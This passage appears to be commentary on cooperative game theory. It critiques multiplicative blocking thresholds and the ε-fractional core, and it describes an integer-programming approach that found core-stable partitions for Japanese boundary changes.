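A limit on gain, however, measures costs as a proportion of the utility people already have. A fixed cost, such as hiring a van, calls for a minimum difference in utility instead. Someone with a utility of 0 meets the threshold with any gain, whatever the factor and however expensive the move. Every member must also meet the threshold. If three people would double their utility and a fourth would gain 10%, the group doesn't block with k = 1.2, although the other three could easily help the fourth with the move.

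The ε-fractional core seems better as a measure of how widespread discontent is than as a model of what people can organise, because real groups rarely form by tossing a coin for each person. A small group of friends may be the most likely to leave, yet barely affect the share of coalitions that block. If there is data on which groups actually meet, drawing coalitions in the same proportions would be more informative.

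Trying the full check first may also be worthwhile. Aziz and colleagues describe work by Weese, Hayashi and Nishikawa, who modelled changes to political boundaries in Japan as fractional games. Their program repeatedly used integer programming to find a blocking coalition and then let that coalition deviate. The program always reached a core stable partition, typically within a few hours, even in games with about 1,000 players.
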